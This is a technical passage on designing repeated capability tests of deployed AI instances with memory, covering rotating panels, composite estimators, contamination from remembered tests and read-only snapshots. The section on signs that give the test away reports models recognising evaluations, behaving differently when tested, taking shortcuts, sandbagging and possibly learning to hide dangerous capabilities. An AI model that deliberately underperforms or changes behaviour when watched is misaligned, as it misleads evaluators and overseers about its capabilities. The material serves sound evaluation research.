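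| Schedule | Tests per unit | Overlap after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian provinces, monthly | 6 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| US 4-8-4, monthly | 8 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Canadian territories, quarterly | 8 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 2-2-2, quarterly | 4 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The 2-2-2 schedule has the same yearly overlap as the territories' schedule but needs half as many tests per instance. It has less overlap between neighbouring quarters and none between quarters six months apart. The next table shows eight quarterly rounds of 2,000 tests each, once the schedule is fully running. Each letter stands for a group of 500 instances.

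| Round | First test | Second test | Third test, after the break | Fourth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | E | B | A |
| 2 | G | F | C | B |
| 3 | H | G | D | C |
| 4 | I | H | E | D |
| 5 | J | I | F | E |
| 6 | K | J | G | F |
| 7 | L | K | H | G |
| 8 | M | L | I | H |

Group F, for example, takes tests in rounds 1 and 2, rests in rounds 3 and 4, and returns for rounds 5 and 6. A tester starting from nothing has no returning groups in round 1, so groups A to E would have to join partway through the timetable and get fewer tests.

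### Composite estimation

With partial overlap, the simplest estimate of this round's exceedance share is the average over all instances in the round. A composite estimate improves on it by also using last round's results. Cantwell explains the method with a sample of two equal groups, each staying for two rounds.

Suppose each group has 1,000 instances. The tester tests groups P and Q in round 1, then Q and R in round 2.

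| | Group P | Group Q | Group R | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.8% | 2.6% | | 2.2% |
| Round 2 | | 3.4% | 2.8% | 3.1% |

The tester starts with last round's estimate, 2.2%, and adds the change seen in the retested group, which is 0.8 points. This gives a second estimate for round 2 of 3.0%. The composite is a weighted average of this figure and the plain one. If $x_{t,J}$ is the share in group $J$ in round $t$, and $k$ is the weight on the updated estimate, then

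$$\hat Y_2 = (1-k)\,\frac{x_{2,Q} + x_{2,R}}{2} + k\left[\frac{x_{1,P} + x_{1,Q}}{2} + (x_{2,Q} - x_{1,Q})\right]$$

With $k = 1/3$, the composite estimate is 3.07%.

The composite is lower than the plain average because group Q looks unusually strong. Q scored higher than P in round 1, probably because stronger instances happened to be drawn, and most of that advantage will remain in round 2. Expanding the formula shows the correction. The round 2 results have weights of 2/3 for Q and 1/3 for R, and the round 1 results have weights of +1/6 for P and −1/6 for Q. The round 1 weights sum to zero, so they introduce no bias as long as P and Q represent the same population. But if an earlier test changed Q's scores, the composite would include that effect.

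Using last round's results also adds noise, so the method helps only if instances' results are correlated enough between rounds. The correlation has to be above 1/3 when $k = 0.2$ and above 1/2 when $k = 1/3$.

Cantwell also allows a version with separate weights for the retested group and the round 1 correction. The table below compares designs at his example correlation of 0.8 and also applies his formulas to a correlation of 0.57, which a bell-curve model gives for a 2% share. All variances are relative to the variance of a change measured with fresh samples, and the composite row uses the best weights for measuring change.

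| Design and estimate | Change, correlation 0.8 | Share, correlation 0.8 | Change, correlation 0.57 | Share, correlation 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, plain | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Half overlap, plain | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Half overlap, composite | 0.405 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Full overlap, plain | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Compositing improves the estimates of both the change and the current share, whereas full overlap improves only the estimate of the change. Compositing does not help under full overlap because there is no new group to compare with the old one.

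Every gain is smaller at a correlation of 0.57 than at 0.8. For 2,000 instances per round and a share near 2%, the standard error of the change is 0.44 percentage points with fresh samples, 0.37 with half overlap, 0.35 with half overlap and compositing, and 0.29 with a fixed panel. Compositing is still worth doing because it requires no extra tests, but its benefit is much smaller.

A tester who wants to rotate for other reasons gives up less precision when the capability is rare and the correlation is lower. A half-rotating sample with compositing needs about twice as many tests as a fixed panel to measure a change equally well at a correlation of 0.8, but only about 1.4 times as many at 0.57. If the capability came from a lasting stored skill, with a correlation of 0.90, the composite's variance would be 0.31 and the fixed panel's 0.10, so the rotating sample would need about three times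 as many tests.

The tester has to choose the weights before knowing the correlation, but a moderate error raises the variance only slightly. If the tester uses the weights for a correlation of 0.8 and the true value is 0.57, the variance of the change is 0.63 instead of 0.61. But if a series of model updates reshuffled the instances so thoroughly that the correlation fell to zero, the same weights would give a variance of 1.18, which is worse than fresh samples. The tester should therefore check the correlation after each major update and return to the plain average if it has collapsed.

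### A more precise estimate that doesn't add up

With half overlap, the tester can measure change even more precisely by giving the retested group most of the weight in both rounds. This needs no data from earlier rounds. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 5/6 for the retested group and 1/6 for the other. Cantwell finds that these weights reduce the variance of the estimated change to 0.33, compared with 0.405 for the composite.

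With this method, the estimated change no longer equals the difference between the two published shares. In the example with groups P, Q and R, the method gives a rise of 0.83 points, while the plain averages, 2.2% and 3.1%, differ by 0.9. The tester could make the figures agree by also using the heavy weights for the round 2 share, but that share's variance would rise from 0.50 to 0.72. The fix would work only until round 3, when R becomes the retested group and needs the heavy weight, so round 2 would have two different estimates.

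Statistical agencies usually require their figures to add up because their users expect it, and a regulator reading a report on AI capabilities would probably expect the same. A tester could still use the heavy weights internally as an early warning, but at a correlation of 0.57 there is almost no reason to, because the variance would be 0.60, barely below the composite's 0.61.

### Regression estimators

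Newer methods also use facts known for the whole population, such as a developer's records of account ages and memory sizes. If the sample happens to include too many instances with large memory stores, and these tend to score higher, a regression can correct the estimate.

In its current survey, Statistics Canada adjusts the weights so that the sample matches known population totals, and it also uses the overlap between consecutive months.

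Some estimators that combine old and new instances have side effects. Konrad and Berger, in *A Multivariate Regression Estimator of Levels and Change for Surveys Over Time*, describe one whose level estimates can drift over a long period when it is set up to measure change. Another works best with different weights for different variables, so subgroup totals may not add up to the overall total. Some also require imputed past values for newcomers.

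Their own method estimates both rounds in a single regression, with a marker for units in both samples. It needs no made-up values and doesn't drift. In simulations with 1,000 units per round, its error in estimating the change between rounds was 4% to 47% lower than the older change-focused method's, according to their tables (their text gives 5% to 53%).

These gains would probably be smaller for AI instances. Konrad and Berger sorted their simulated population into four layers using the quantity they wanted to estimate, which a real tester couldn't do. Their data also followed a bell curve, and the background facts were as strongly correlated with the outcome as outcomes in different rounds were with each other. For AI instances, a background fact such as account age may barely predict whether an instance is among the 2% that can find exploitable flaws in software. The method is most likely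 to help if a developer has records closely related to the capability, such as a list of the skills each instance has saved.

### What overlap costs

Every retest could have been used to test a new instance instead. Over eight rounds of 2,000 tests, a fixed panel covers 2,000 distinct instances. A sample that replaces half its members with new instances each round covers 2,000 in the first round and 1,000 more in each of the other seven, for a total of 9,000. Drawing a fresh sample every round covers 16,000.

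This matters most when the tester is looking for something very rare. The third column below gives the chance of finding at least one instance above the threshold if 1 in 10,000 are above it and no instance ever crosses it. The last column gives the standard error of the average share over all eight rounds, assuming a share of 2% and a correlation of 0.57 between any two rounds.

| Design | Distinct instances | Chance of finding at least one | Standard error of the average (percentage points) |
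|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel | 2,000 | 18% | 0.25 |
| 2-2-2 | 6,500 | 48% | 0.16 |
| Half replaced each round | 9,000 | 59% | 0.14 |
| Fresh samples | 16,000 | 80% | 0.11 |

The fixed panel does somewhat better if instances change, because a member below the threshold in round 1 may be above it in round 5. But it would still miss every strong instance outside its 2,000 members. Its average is also much less precise.

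*Estimation of Time-Dependent Parameters in Linear Models Using Cross-Sections, Panels, or Both* (Nijman and Verbeek, 1990) uses data on Dutch household spending to calculate how large a cost difference would change the choice between a panel and fresh samples. A household's food spending was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.76 between months. For measuring change, a panel was better unless interviewing different households each month cost less than 0.24 times as much as interviewing the same ones. For estimating the annual average, different households each month were better unless interviewing them cost more than 9.4 times as much.

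For eight rounds of testing AI instances at a correlation of 0.57, the same formulas show that a fixed panel estimates change more precisely unless fresh samples cost less than 0.43 times as much as the panel. For the eight-round average, fresh samples are more precise unless they cost about five times as much as the panel or more.

### How long to keep an instance, and what a retest costs

Nijman, Verbeek and van Soest (1991), in *The efficiency of rotating-panel designs in an analysis-of-variance model*, asked how many rounds each unit should stay. Their model splits a result into an average for the round, a lasting difference between units, and noise:

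$$y_{it} = \mu_t + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Under this model, two results from the same unit are equally correlated no matter how many rounds apart they are. They then calculated the variance of the best weighted estimate, which uses all earlier rounds, not just the most recent one.

Their budget formula includes the relative cost of a repeat test, $a$. If the budget would pay for $B$ first tests in each round, a tester who keeps each unit for $m$ rounds can afford

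$$n_m = \frac{mB}{1 + (m-1)a}$$

tests per round. The table gives their variances for the latest round at a correlation of 0.6, relative to fresh samples. For the half-price columns, the budget formula has been applied to their figures.

| Rounds each unit stays | Latest change, equal costs | Latest change, retests at half price | Average of last two rounds, equal costs | Average of last two rounds, retests at half price |
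|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fresh samples) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 1.15 | 0.72 |

At equal costs, most of the gain for measuring change comes from testing each instance a second time. A fixed panel would reduce the variance to 0.40, so keeping instances beyond the fourth round would add very little. The real gain from keeping instances longer is probably even smaller, because the model doesn't account for correlations that fade with time.

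Nijman and colleagues found that the best length of time to keep someone in a panel is usually either the shortest or the longest allowed. The longest was best for measuring change or the current level, while the best length for measuring averages depended on the costs and the correlation. They set an upper limit in advance because repeated interviews can change people's answers and lead some to drop out. Their results assume that the tester knows the correlation. Konrad and Berger cite a 2020 comparison in which this kind of theoretically best estimate did worse than ordinary composite estimates when statisticians had to estimate the correlations from data.

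Repeat interviews in household surveys are often cheaper than first ones, because an interviewer has to find the home and explain the survey only once and can often telephone after that. Nijman and colleagues use figures from a long-running American household panel to estimate that a repeat interview costs 0.6 to 0.8 times as much as a first one.

For AI instances, the ratio would depend on who does the testing. A developer with access to every instance pays mainly for computing, which costs about the same each time, so the equal-cost columns are the better guide. An outside evaluator may have to recruit each owner, get permission and set up access before running anything. If that costs as much as the test, a retest costs half as much as a first test. For the price of 2,000 fresh tests per round, the evaluator could then run 2,667 by keeping each instance for two rounds, or 3,200 by keeping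 it for four. Rotation would then be better even for the two-round average.

A split panel is most useful for estimating the level in each round. With six rounds, equal costs and a correlation of 0.6, spending 56% of the budget on the permanent part gives a variance 26% lower than either a full panel or entirely fresh samples. For measuring change alone, Nijman and Verbeek show that one of those two designs is always at least as precise as a split panel.

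## How a test changes an instance that remembers it

Overlap makes a panel more precise only if an instance's second score is what it would have been without the first test. Surveys of farm acreage can safely assume this, but the assumption is doubtful for a chatbot that takes notes. Test contamination is any change that an earlier test causes in an instance's later score. A test can change an instance in at least six ways, and researchers have measured only some of them. They don't all shift the measured exceedance share in the same direction.

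### Questions and answers saved as memories

A feature that curates past chats will process a test like any other conversation. By the next round, the instance may have notes on the questions and its answers. If the tester reuses the questions to keep the rounds comparable, the instance can look up its old answers.

The effect of a remembered test on an instance's score depends on feedback. An instance that never learns which answers were right will save its mistakes along with its successes and mostly repeat its first performance. The measured share would then barely move, but the panel would look more stable than the population, because repeated answers hide the randomness that normally produces false crossings. Many agent tasks do give feedback, such as an error message when a program fails, and an instance that saves the correction will do better next time. Remembering the test therefore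 probably raises the measured share, and more so for agent tasks than for multiple-choice questions.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents gain from remembering earlier tasks. Each agent works through a series of related problems in one of six fields. In the database task, it answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under deliberately cryptic names, with up to 15 exploratory queries per question. Its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers that the column "vrf" marks verified status doesn't have to work that out again.

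The researchers ran each system on the same problems with its history and without it. If $\bar r^{\,sf}$ and $\bar r^{\,sl}$ are the average rewards with and without history, and $r_{max}$ is the highest possible average reward, the normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,sf} - \bar r^{\,sl}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{\,sl}}$$

A gain of 25% means that remembering closed a quarter of the gap between the system's performance without memory and the maximum. The table shows eight of the twelve systems.

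| Kind of memory | Model | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Claude Code, one long conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| Mem0, automatic extraction and retrieval | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Full history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| Notes the model writes for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| ACE, a running playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
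| Notes the model writes for itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |
| Full history in the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% |

All twelve systems gained on average. A gain of this size could matter a great deal near a threshold. In the earlier example, three of ten instances reached the threshold of 70 in round 1. If remembering the first test closes 20% of each instance's gap to 100, the next two instances, which scored 65 and 62, rise to 72 and 69.6. The share reaching the threshold rises from 30% to 40%, although ordinary use has taught the instances nothing.

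A typical capability test would probably have a smaller effect. Asawa and colleagues chose tasks in which earlier problems contain clues to later ones, and their agents received feedback as they worked. Even so, the best system gained almost nothing on three of the six tasks, including poker. Stored experience also often hurt performance. When the database's table names and formats changed halfway through, agents tended to keep their early wrong beliefs even after feedback that their answers were incorrect.

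How much carries over depends on how similar the two tests are. With GPT-5.4, the full history and the ACE playbook helped almost entirely through practice on one version of a task, and the benefit mostly disappeared when the version changed. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found something similar across coding, research and reasoning tasks. It compared ordinary task sequences, where earlier solutions may not be reusable, with sequences built so that they are. In the ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. A tester could therefore reduce contamination by writing new questions for each round, but would then have to show that the new and old questions are equally hard.

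Remembering helps more often than it hurts when the tasks are related. On one benchmark in *SCLATE* (2026), a test platform for agents that learn as they work, agents with memory outscored the same agents without it, for every model and every memory setup. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

### Solutions stored as reusable skills

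A saved answer helps with one question, but a saved method can help with every question of its kind. The most dramatic example comes from Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, who gave language models a memory that they edit themselves. Before the model answers problem $x_i$, the system retrieves $R_i$, the three most similar earlier problems together with the model's own answers. The model first revises its memory $M$ and then uses it to write an answer $\tilde y_i$:

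$$M_i = \mathrm{Cur}(M_{i-1}, x_i, R_i), \qquad \tilde y_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i)$$

Cur and Gen are the same model with different instructions. Nobody tells the model whether an answer was right, so it has to judge what is worth keeping.

One of the tests was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a minimal prompt and 99% with the memory. Early in the series, it had written a short Python program that tries every combination, which it saved and reused from then on.

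The better prompt explains only a small part of the difference. When Suzgun and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full instructions, including those for writing and running code, but kept the memory empty, it solved 19%. So the instructions account for 9 points of the improvement, and saving and reusing solutions accounts for the other 80.

This shows that contamination can be large, but it doesn't measure contamination in a consumer product. One program solves every Game of 24 puzzle, whereas few real tests consist of a hundred versions of the same problem. A consumer memory feature may also save facts about its user but not working code. The effect also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%, and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini gained little because they had few correct solutions to save.

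GPT-4o also improved during a single series of puzzles. An instance that takes notes as it works can improve during its first test, so even a fresh sample may overstate what instances can do in ordinary use. A tester can limit this by starting each question from the same saved state.

Stored skills therefore raise the share on tasks related to the test. *ContinualSkillBench* supports this more broadly, with 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields. Agents that did the subtasks in sequence generally performed better, though the gains varied widely between models and fields.

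Remembering a test can make an instance worse at unrelated tasks. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a coding model through 27 randomly ordered series of program repairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.063 higher when its memory kept separate skills for each type of task than when all types shared one memory, and 0.055 higher than when its memory was never updated. With the shared memory, the model therefore scored 0.008 lower than with no updates. A skill learned from a bookkeeping test might likewise slightly impair an instance's programming.

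The gains may also fade as the memory accumulates edits. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares memories a model builds in one pass from a whole pool of experience with memories it revises batch by batch. As the title suggests, repeated revision can spoil notes that were useful at first. Deployed instances revise their memory piecemeal, so a skill learned from a spring test may be less useful by autumn.

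### Test chats that retrain an adapter

If a tenant's adapter is trained on the tenant's conversations, the test chats will become part of its training data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that frequent testing of models that learn continuously would keep an evaluation up to date, but might teach the model to pass evaluations instead of becoming safer. That would raise the measured share of instances with a harmless capability, and it could lower the measured share with a dangerous one by teaching instances to hide it.

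Experiments suggest that repeated training can also damage the model. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that train past experience into a model's weights, which most earlier work had tried only once. Over several rounds of this training, the model's capabilities progressively collapsed. But this damage comes from all the training data, and a few test chats among thousands of ordinary ones would probably contribute very little to it.

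It is hard to measure how much a test changes an instance by this route. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that resetting an agent with updated weights takes more than clearing a database. An experimenter has to separate the weight updates made during use from the state that persists afterwards, and both from what the agent later uses.

### Refusals that carry over

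Testing for a dangerous capability means asking for things a model ought to refuse. Suppose an instance declines to look for exploitable flaws in a program, then saves a note that its user asked for help with hacking. In the next round, that note is part of the prompt, and the instance may refuse sooner or refuse related requests it would otherwise have accepted. If it does, its score falls even though its ability hasn't changed, which lowers the measured share of instances with the capability.

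This route is a conjecture. The closest evidence is that agents in Continual Learning Bench tend to hold on to early wrong beliefs, which suggests that a first judgement about a user could also persist. The opposite effect is possible too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model that learns from its users might become less inclined to refuse, because people who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason. A test script that repeats each refused request with a better excuse could have the same effect on an instance and raise its score.

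### Signs that give the test away

An instance may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) calls this "eval-awareness". Gonzales (2026) reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* that OpenAI finds each generation of models better at detecting tests. The models notice inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke certain behaviour. A setting that looked realistic to one generation can therefore look artificial to the next.

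Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared whether six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable real use, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Gonzales.

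Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models knew about the test. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between test and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

This matters for panels because an instance that remembers the first test could infer what the second one is about. A note such as "user ran a series of tasks on software flaws" implies an objective for the tasks, which may be right or wrong. No one has tested this on instances with memory, but it suggests that removing the word "test" from the prompt wouldn't be enough to prevent contamination.

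A newer model may behave differently just because it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests.

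These experiments measured how models chose to behave, while a capability score measures what they manage to do. Behaviour can affect the score, since a model that stops taking shortcuts may complete fewer tasks. *Evaluation Awareness*, by O'Brien, describes a more direct effect called sandbagging, in which models recognise a capability test and deliberately underperform. Recognition therefore probably lowers the measured share for dangerous capabilities, but the direction of its effect is unclear for harmless ones.

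Unlike the other routes, this one also affects instances that nobody has tested before. If a model update between two rounds makes every instance better at spotting tests, even comparing two fresh samples will give a biased estimate of the change in capability.

### Owners who see the test

A test that is run inside an owner's account may appear in the chat history. An owner who sees the instance finish a month's bookkeeping may start giving it bookkeeping, and the instance will then save notes and skills it would not otherwise have. This would raise the share. Another owner might dislike the intrusion and clear the memory or turn it off, which would probably lower the share for tasks that benefit from memory.

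These are real gains or losses of capability in ordinary use, but they mislead the tester because the untested instances that the panel represents haven't changed in the same way.

In a workplace, a test can also affect instances outside the sample. If a tester runs a task in a public channel whose memory all colleagues share, every other channel may be able to use the saved solution. A new channel from the same company would then be contaminated when it joined the next round, even though it had never been tested.

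### Repeated interviews with people

Survey statisticians have dealt with a similar problem, which they call panel conditioning, for decades. The resulting error is called time-in-sample bias. Cantwell gives the example of a respondent who realises that certain answers lead to extra questions and starts to avoid them. Interviewers also change their behaviour, for instance by skipping part of a question because the respondent has heard it before. In a 1975 paper, *The Effects of Rotation Group Bias on Estimates from Panel Surveys*, Barbara Bailar found evidence of such bias in the US Current Population Survey and examined its effect on composite estimates.

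A related bias helped to end one rotating design. Until 1997, the US Census Bureau's retail and wholesale surveys asked each firm for its sales in the last two months. Firms tended to report lower sales for a month that had just ended than other firms reported for the same month a month later. According to Cantwell, this made the estimators perform badly and was one reason the Bureau adopted a new design. This bias came from when firms reported, not how many interviews they had given, but in capability tests, two groups that should give the same answer on average may also differ because of where they are in the schedule.

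Evidence from humans is a poor guide to the size or direction of the effect in AI instances. Boredom may lead people to give shorter answers, but instances don't get bored. An instance may also have all hundred questions from a test on file, while a person is unlikely to remember them. The formulas for the bias are still the same in both cases.

### How much of the bias reaches each estimate

Let $c_1$ be the shift in the exceedance share at an instance's first test, relative to the untested population. This shift includes learning during the test and reactions to recognising that it is a test. Let $c_2$ be the shift at the second test, which also includes anything carried over from the first. If the true shares are $P_1$ and $P_2$, a fixed panel measures $P_1 + c_1$ and then $P_2 + c_2$, so the first change it measures is off by $c_2 - c_1$.

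Now take a sample in which each instance stays for two rounds and half the sample is new each time. Once the schedule is running, every round contains equal numbers of first and second tests, and the plain average is

$$P_t + \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2}$$

The level is wrong, but it is wrong by the same amount in every round, so the difference between two rounds is unbiased.

Composite weights, which also use last round's results, leave the level further off. Cantwell's composite gives this round's retested group a weight of $\alpha$ and the newcomers $1-\alpha$. From the previous round, it subtracts $\beta$ times the retested group's first result and adds $\beta$ times the result of the group that has since left, which was then taking its second test. The shifts add up to

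$$(1-\alpha)c_1 + \alpha c_2 - \beta c_1 + \beta c_2 = c_1 + (\alpha + \beta)(c_2 - c_1)$$

For the plain average, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0, so half of $c_2 - c_1$ enters the estimated level. When the correlation between an instance's two results is 0.8, the best weights for measuring change are $\alpha = 0.6565$ and $\beta = 0.2435$, and 90% enters. With the best weights, this share is $\alpha + \beta$, which simplifies to $(1 + r)/2$, where $r$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.57, it is about 79%. A higher correlation increases both the gain from compositing and the share of contamination that enters the estimated level.

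Suppose the true share is 2% in every round, the first test causes no shift, and every later test raises the share by one percentage point. The composite row uses the weights for a correlation of 0.8.

| Design and estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Fixed panel | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Half replaced, plain average | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
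| Half replaced, composite | 2.0% | 2.66% | 2.90% | 2.90% |

The fixed panel shows a false one-point rise. With 2,000 instances and a standard error of about 0.3 points, the tester would call the rise highly statistically significant.

Estimating change separately, with 5/6 of the weight on the retested group in both rounds, has a worse flaw. The retested group takes its first test in the earlier round and its second in the later one, so two-thirds of $c_2 - c_1$ enters every estimate of change. In the example, the tester would report a false rise of 0.67 points in every round from the third onwards. At a correlation of 0.57, the best weights are less extreme, but the false rise would still be 0.40 points.

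A fairly small shift can cancel a fixed panel's advantage in precision. In the earlier example of 2,000 instances and a rise from 2% to 3%, the standard error of the change was 0.32 points for a fixed panel and 0.41 with half overlap. Measured by average squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, the fixed panel becomes less accurate than half overlap once $c_2 - c_1$ exceeds 0.27 points, or five or six instances out of 2,000. At 0.38 points, or about eight instances, it also becomes less accurate than fresh samples.

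### When the cancellation fails

The plain difference is unbiased only if every round contains the same mix of first and later tests. This is never true at the start, because every instance in round 1 is taking its first test. The change from round 1 to round 2 therefore contains half of $c_2 - c_1$ with the plain average and 66% of it with the composite. The composite adds another 24% between rounds 2 and 3 before it settles. With the 2-2-2 schedule, the mix isn't balanced until round 6, so the first unbiased difference is between rounds 6 and 7. A tester who expects contamination should leave the opening rounds out when measuring change.

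If a developer redesigns the memory feature, the shift itself changes and no longer cancels. In Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4 gained 7.8% from its own notes and 20.2% from Mem0, so a developer could more than double the effect of an earlier test by changing only the memory system. Suppose a redesign raises $c_2 - c_1$ from 0.4 to 1.0 points. The plain average would show a false rise of 0.3 points in the next round. The composite would show a false rise of 0.39 points in that round and another 0.15 in the round after. This matters in practice because developers have been replacing their memory systems about once a year, and a tester would especially want to measure the change in capability after such an update.

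Uneven churn changes the mix of tests. Suppose 1,000 instances are due for a second test and 400 of them have left, while all 1,000 newcomers are available. Second tests then make up 37.5% of the results instead of 50%, so the plain average over all instances includes proportionally less of $c_2 - c_1$. The tester can fix this by giving the two groups' shares equal weight. But the remaining 600 may not be typical. If owners who use memory heavily are more likely to stay, a larger proportion of the second-test group will remember the first test, and $c_2$ will rise even though no instance reacts differently to testing.

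The algebra also assumes that the shift adds the same number of points whatever the true share is, which is unlikely for a rare capability. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a remembered test raises each instance's score by 0.2 standard deviations. When the true share is 2%, the second-test group shows 3.2%, a shift of 1.2 points. When the true share is 3%, more instances are just below the threshold, so the same boost gives 4.6%, a shift of 1.6 points. A half-rotating sample would then show a rise of about 1.2 points instead of 1.0. This error is much smaller than that of a fixed panel, which would show a rise of 2.6 points, but it exaggerates growth whenever the capability is spreading.

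## Testing a saved copy instead of the live instance

Nobody can make a survey respondent forget an interview, but a tester can avoid this problem with an AI instance by copying the files that hold its state and testing the copy. The instance that the owner uses never receives the test questions. A read-only snapshot is a saved copy of an instance's state that a tester can run without writing anything back to it.

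### The procedure

The tester first takes a snapshot of everything that personalizes the instance, including its memory store, past chats, files, saved skills, settings and any adapter. They also record the base model's version and the developer's instructions to it, since the same memory can produce different answers with a different model.

Next, the tester blocks all writes to memory, including those from background processes that curate it after a chat ends. In some systems, the block must also cover the side effects of reading. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes designs in which less-used records fade over time. Looking up a record in such a system may keep it from fading, so the tester should freeze usage counts along with the text.

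Every question then starts from the same copy, so nothing the model works out on question 1 can help it with question 2. Afterwards, the tester discards the working copy and, if the owner has agreed, keeps the untouched original.

Some commercial products already have most of the features this requires. On the platform described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a memory store is a folder that a developer attaches to an agent's session. A store attached as read-only rejects writes, and the platform saves a version after every change. But it may delete old versions after 30 days, so a tester who wants to compare spring with autumn has to export the spring copy in spring.

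If every test runs on a memory that has never contained a test, and the base model stays the same, a fixed panel shows no false change from earlier testing and remains more precise than fresh samples.

### Repeat runs and later tests

A stored copy also lets the tester run the same instance many times. Suppose the threshold is 70 correct answers out of 100, and an instance solves each task 66% of the time. In a single run, it has a 23% chance of reaching 70 by luck. If the tester runs it once in each of two rounds, there is about a 35% chance that it will appear to cross the threshold without having changed. If the tester averages ten runs per round, that chance falls below 1%. A live instance with memory might learn from the first run and do better in the other nine.

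The tester can also run new tests on old snapshots. If someone writes a better test of software hacking in the third year, the tester can run it on copies from the first and second years too and get scores for all three years. A household survey can't do this, because interviewers can't question respondents as they were two years ago.

### An experiment with growing memories

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) used read-only snapshots to study whether agents become less safe as ordinary memories accumulate. In one of their examples, an AI office assistant in a medical practice stores notes about one diabetic patient's treatment, and months later it copies some of them into a reply to another diabetic patient. Nobody has attacked the system, and the assistant would not have made the mistake with an empty memory.

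Simply counting such mistakes over time would be misleading. When the researchers ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory. The messages became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

They therefore kept the test fixed and varied only the memory. At checkpoints 200 interactions apart, they reset the agent, fed it the first $L$ interactions in a stream of office messages, and then gave it 40 fixed test messages, or probes, in read-only mode. Two streams were synthetic, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each. The rest came from Enron mailboxes.

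Each probe also had a matched run without memory, using the same model and settings. The researchers attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. If $U_a(x,L)$ is 1 when all three conditions hold for probe $x$ and memory design $a$, and 0 otherwise, then the violation rate is

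$$q_a(L) = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{x} U_a(x,L)$$

They compared eight memory designs. The rate usually rose with $L$, but how much depended on the design. Designs that search widely through old material reached roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the synthetic streams. The rate for a short-term memory, which favours recent messages, stayed flat, often at 0.1 to 0.2. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower but followed a similar trend.

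Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the messages, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one, to test whether their order mattered. Most of the upward trend remained, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. The exception was MemTree, which organises memories in a tree and had a much lower rate after full shuffling. A tester who rebuilds an instance from its chat logs, instead of copying its memory, should therefore keep the messages in their original order.

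The researchers chose the probes from messages that had caused a violation in at least one memory design during a pilot, so these rates are not estimates of how often deployed agents fail. A random set of messages showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

The automated judge also overcounted violations. Human reviewers checked 855 pairs of answers and confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, though they found none that it had missed. The researchers argue that such errors raise the rate equally at every checkpoint and so can't create a trend. This is less certain than they suggest, because one common error was mistaking a person's own records for somebody else's, which can happen only once the memory contains such records.

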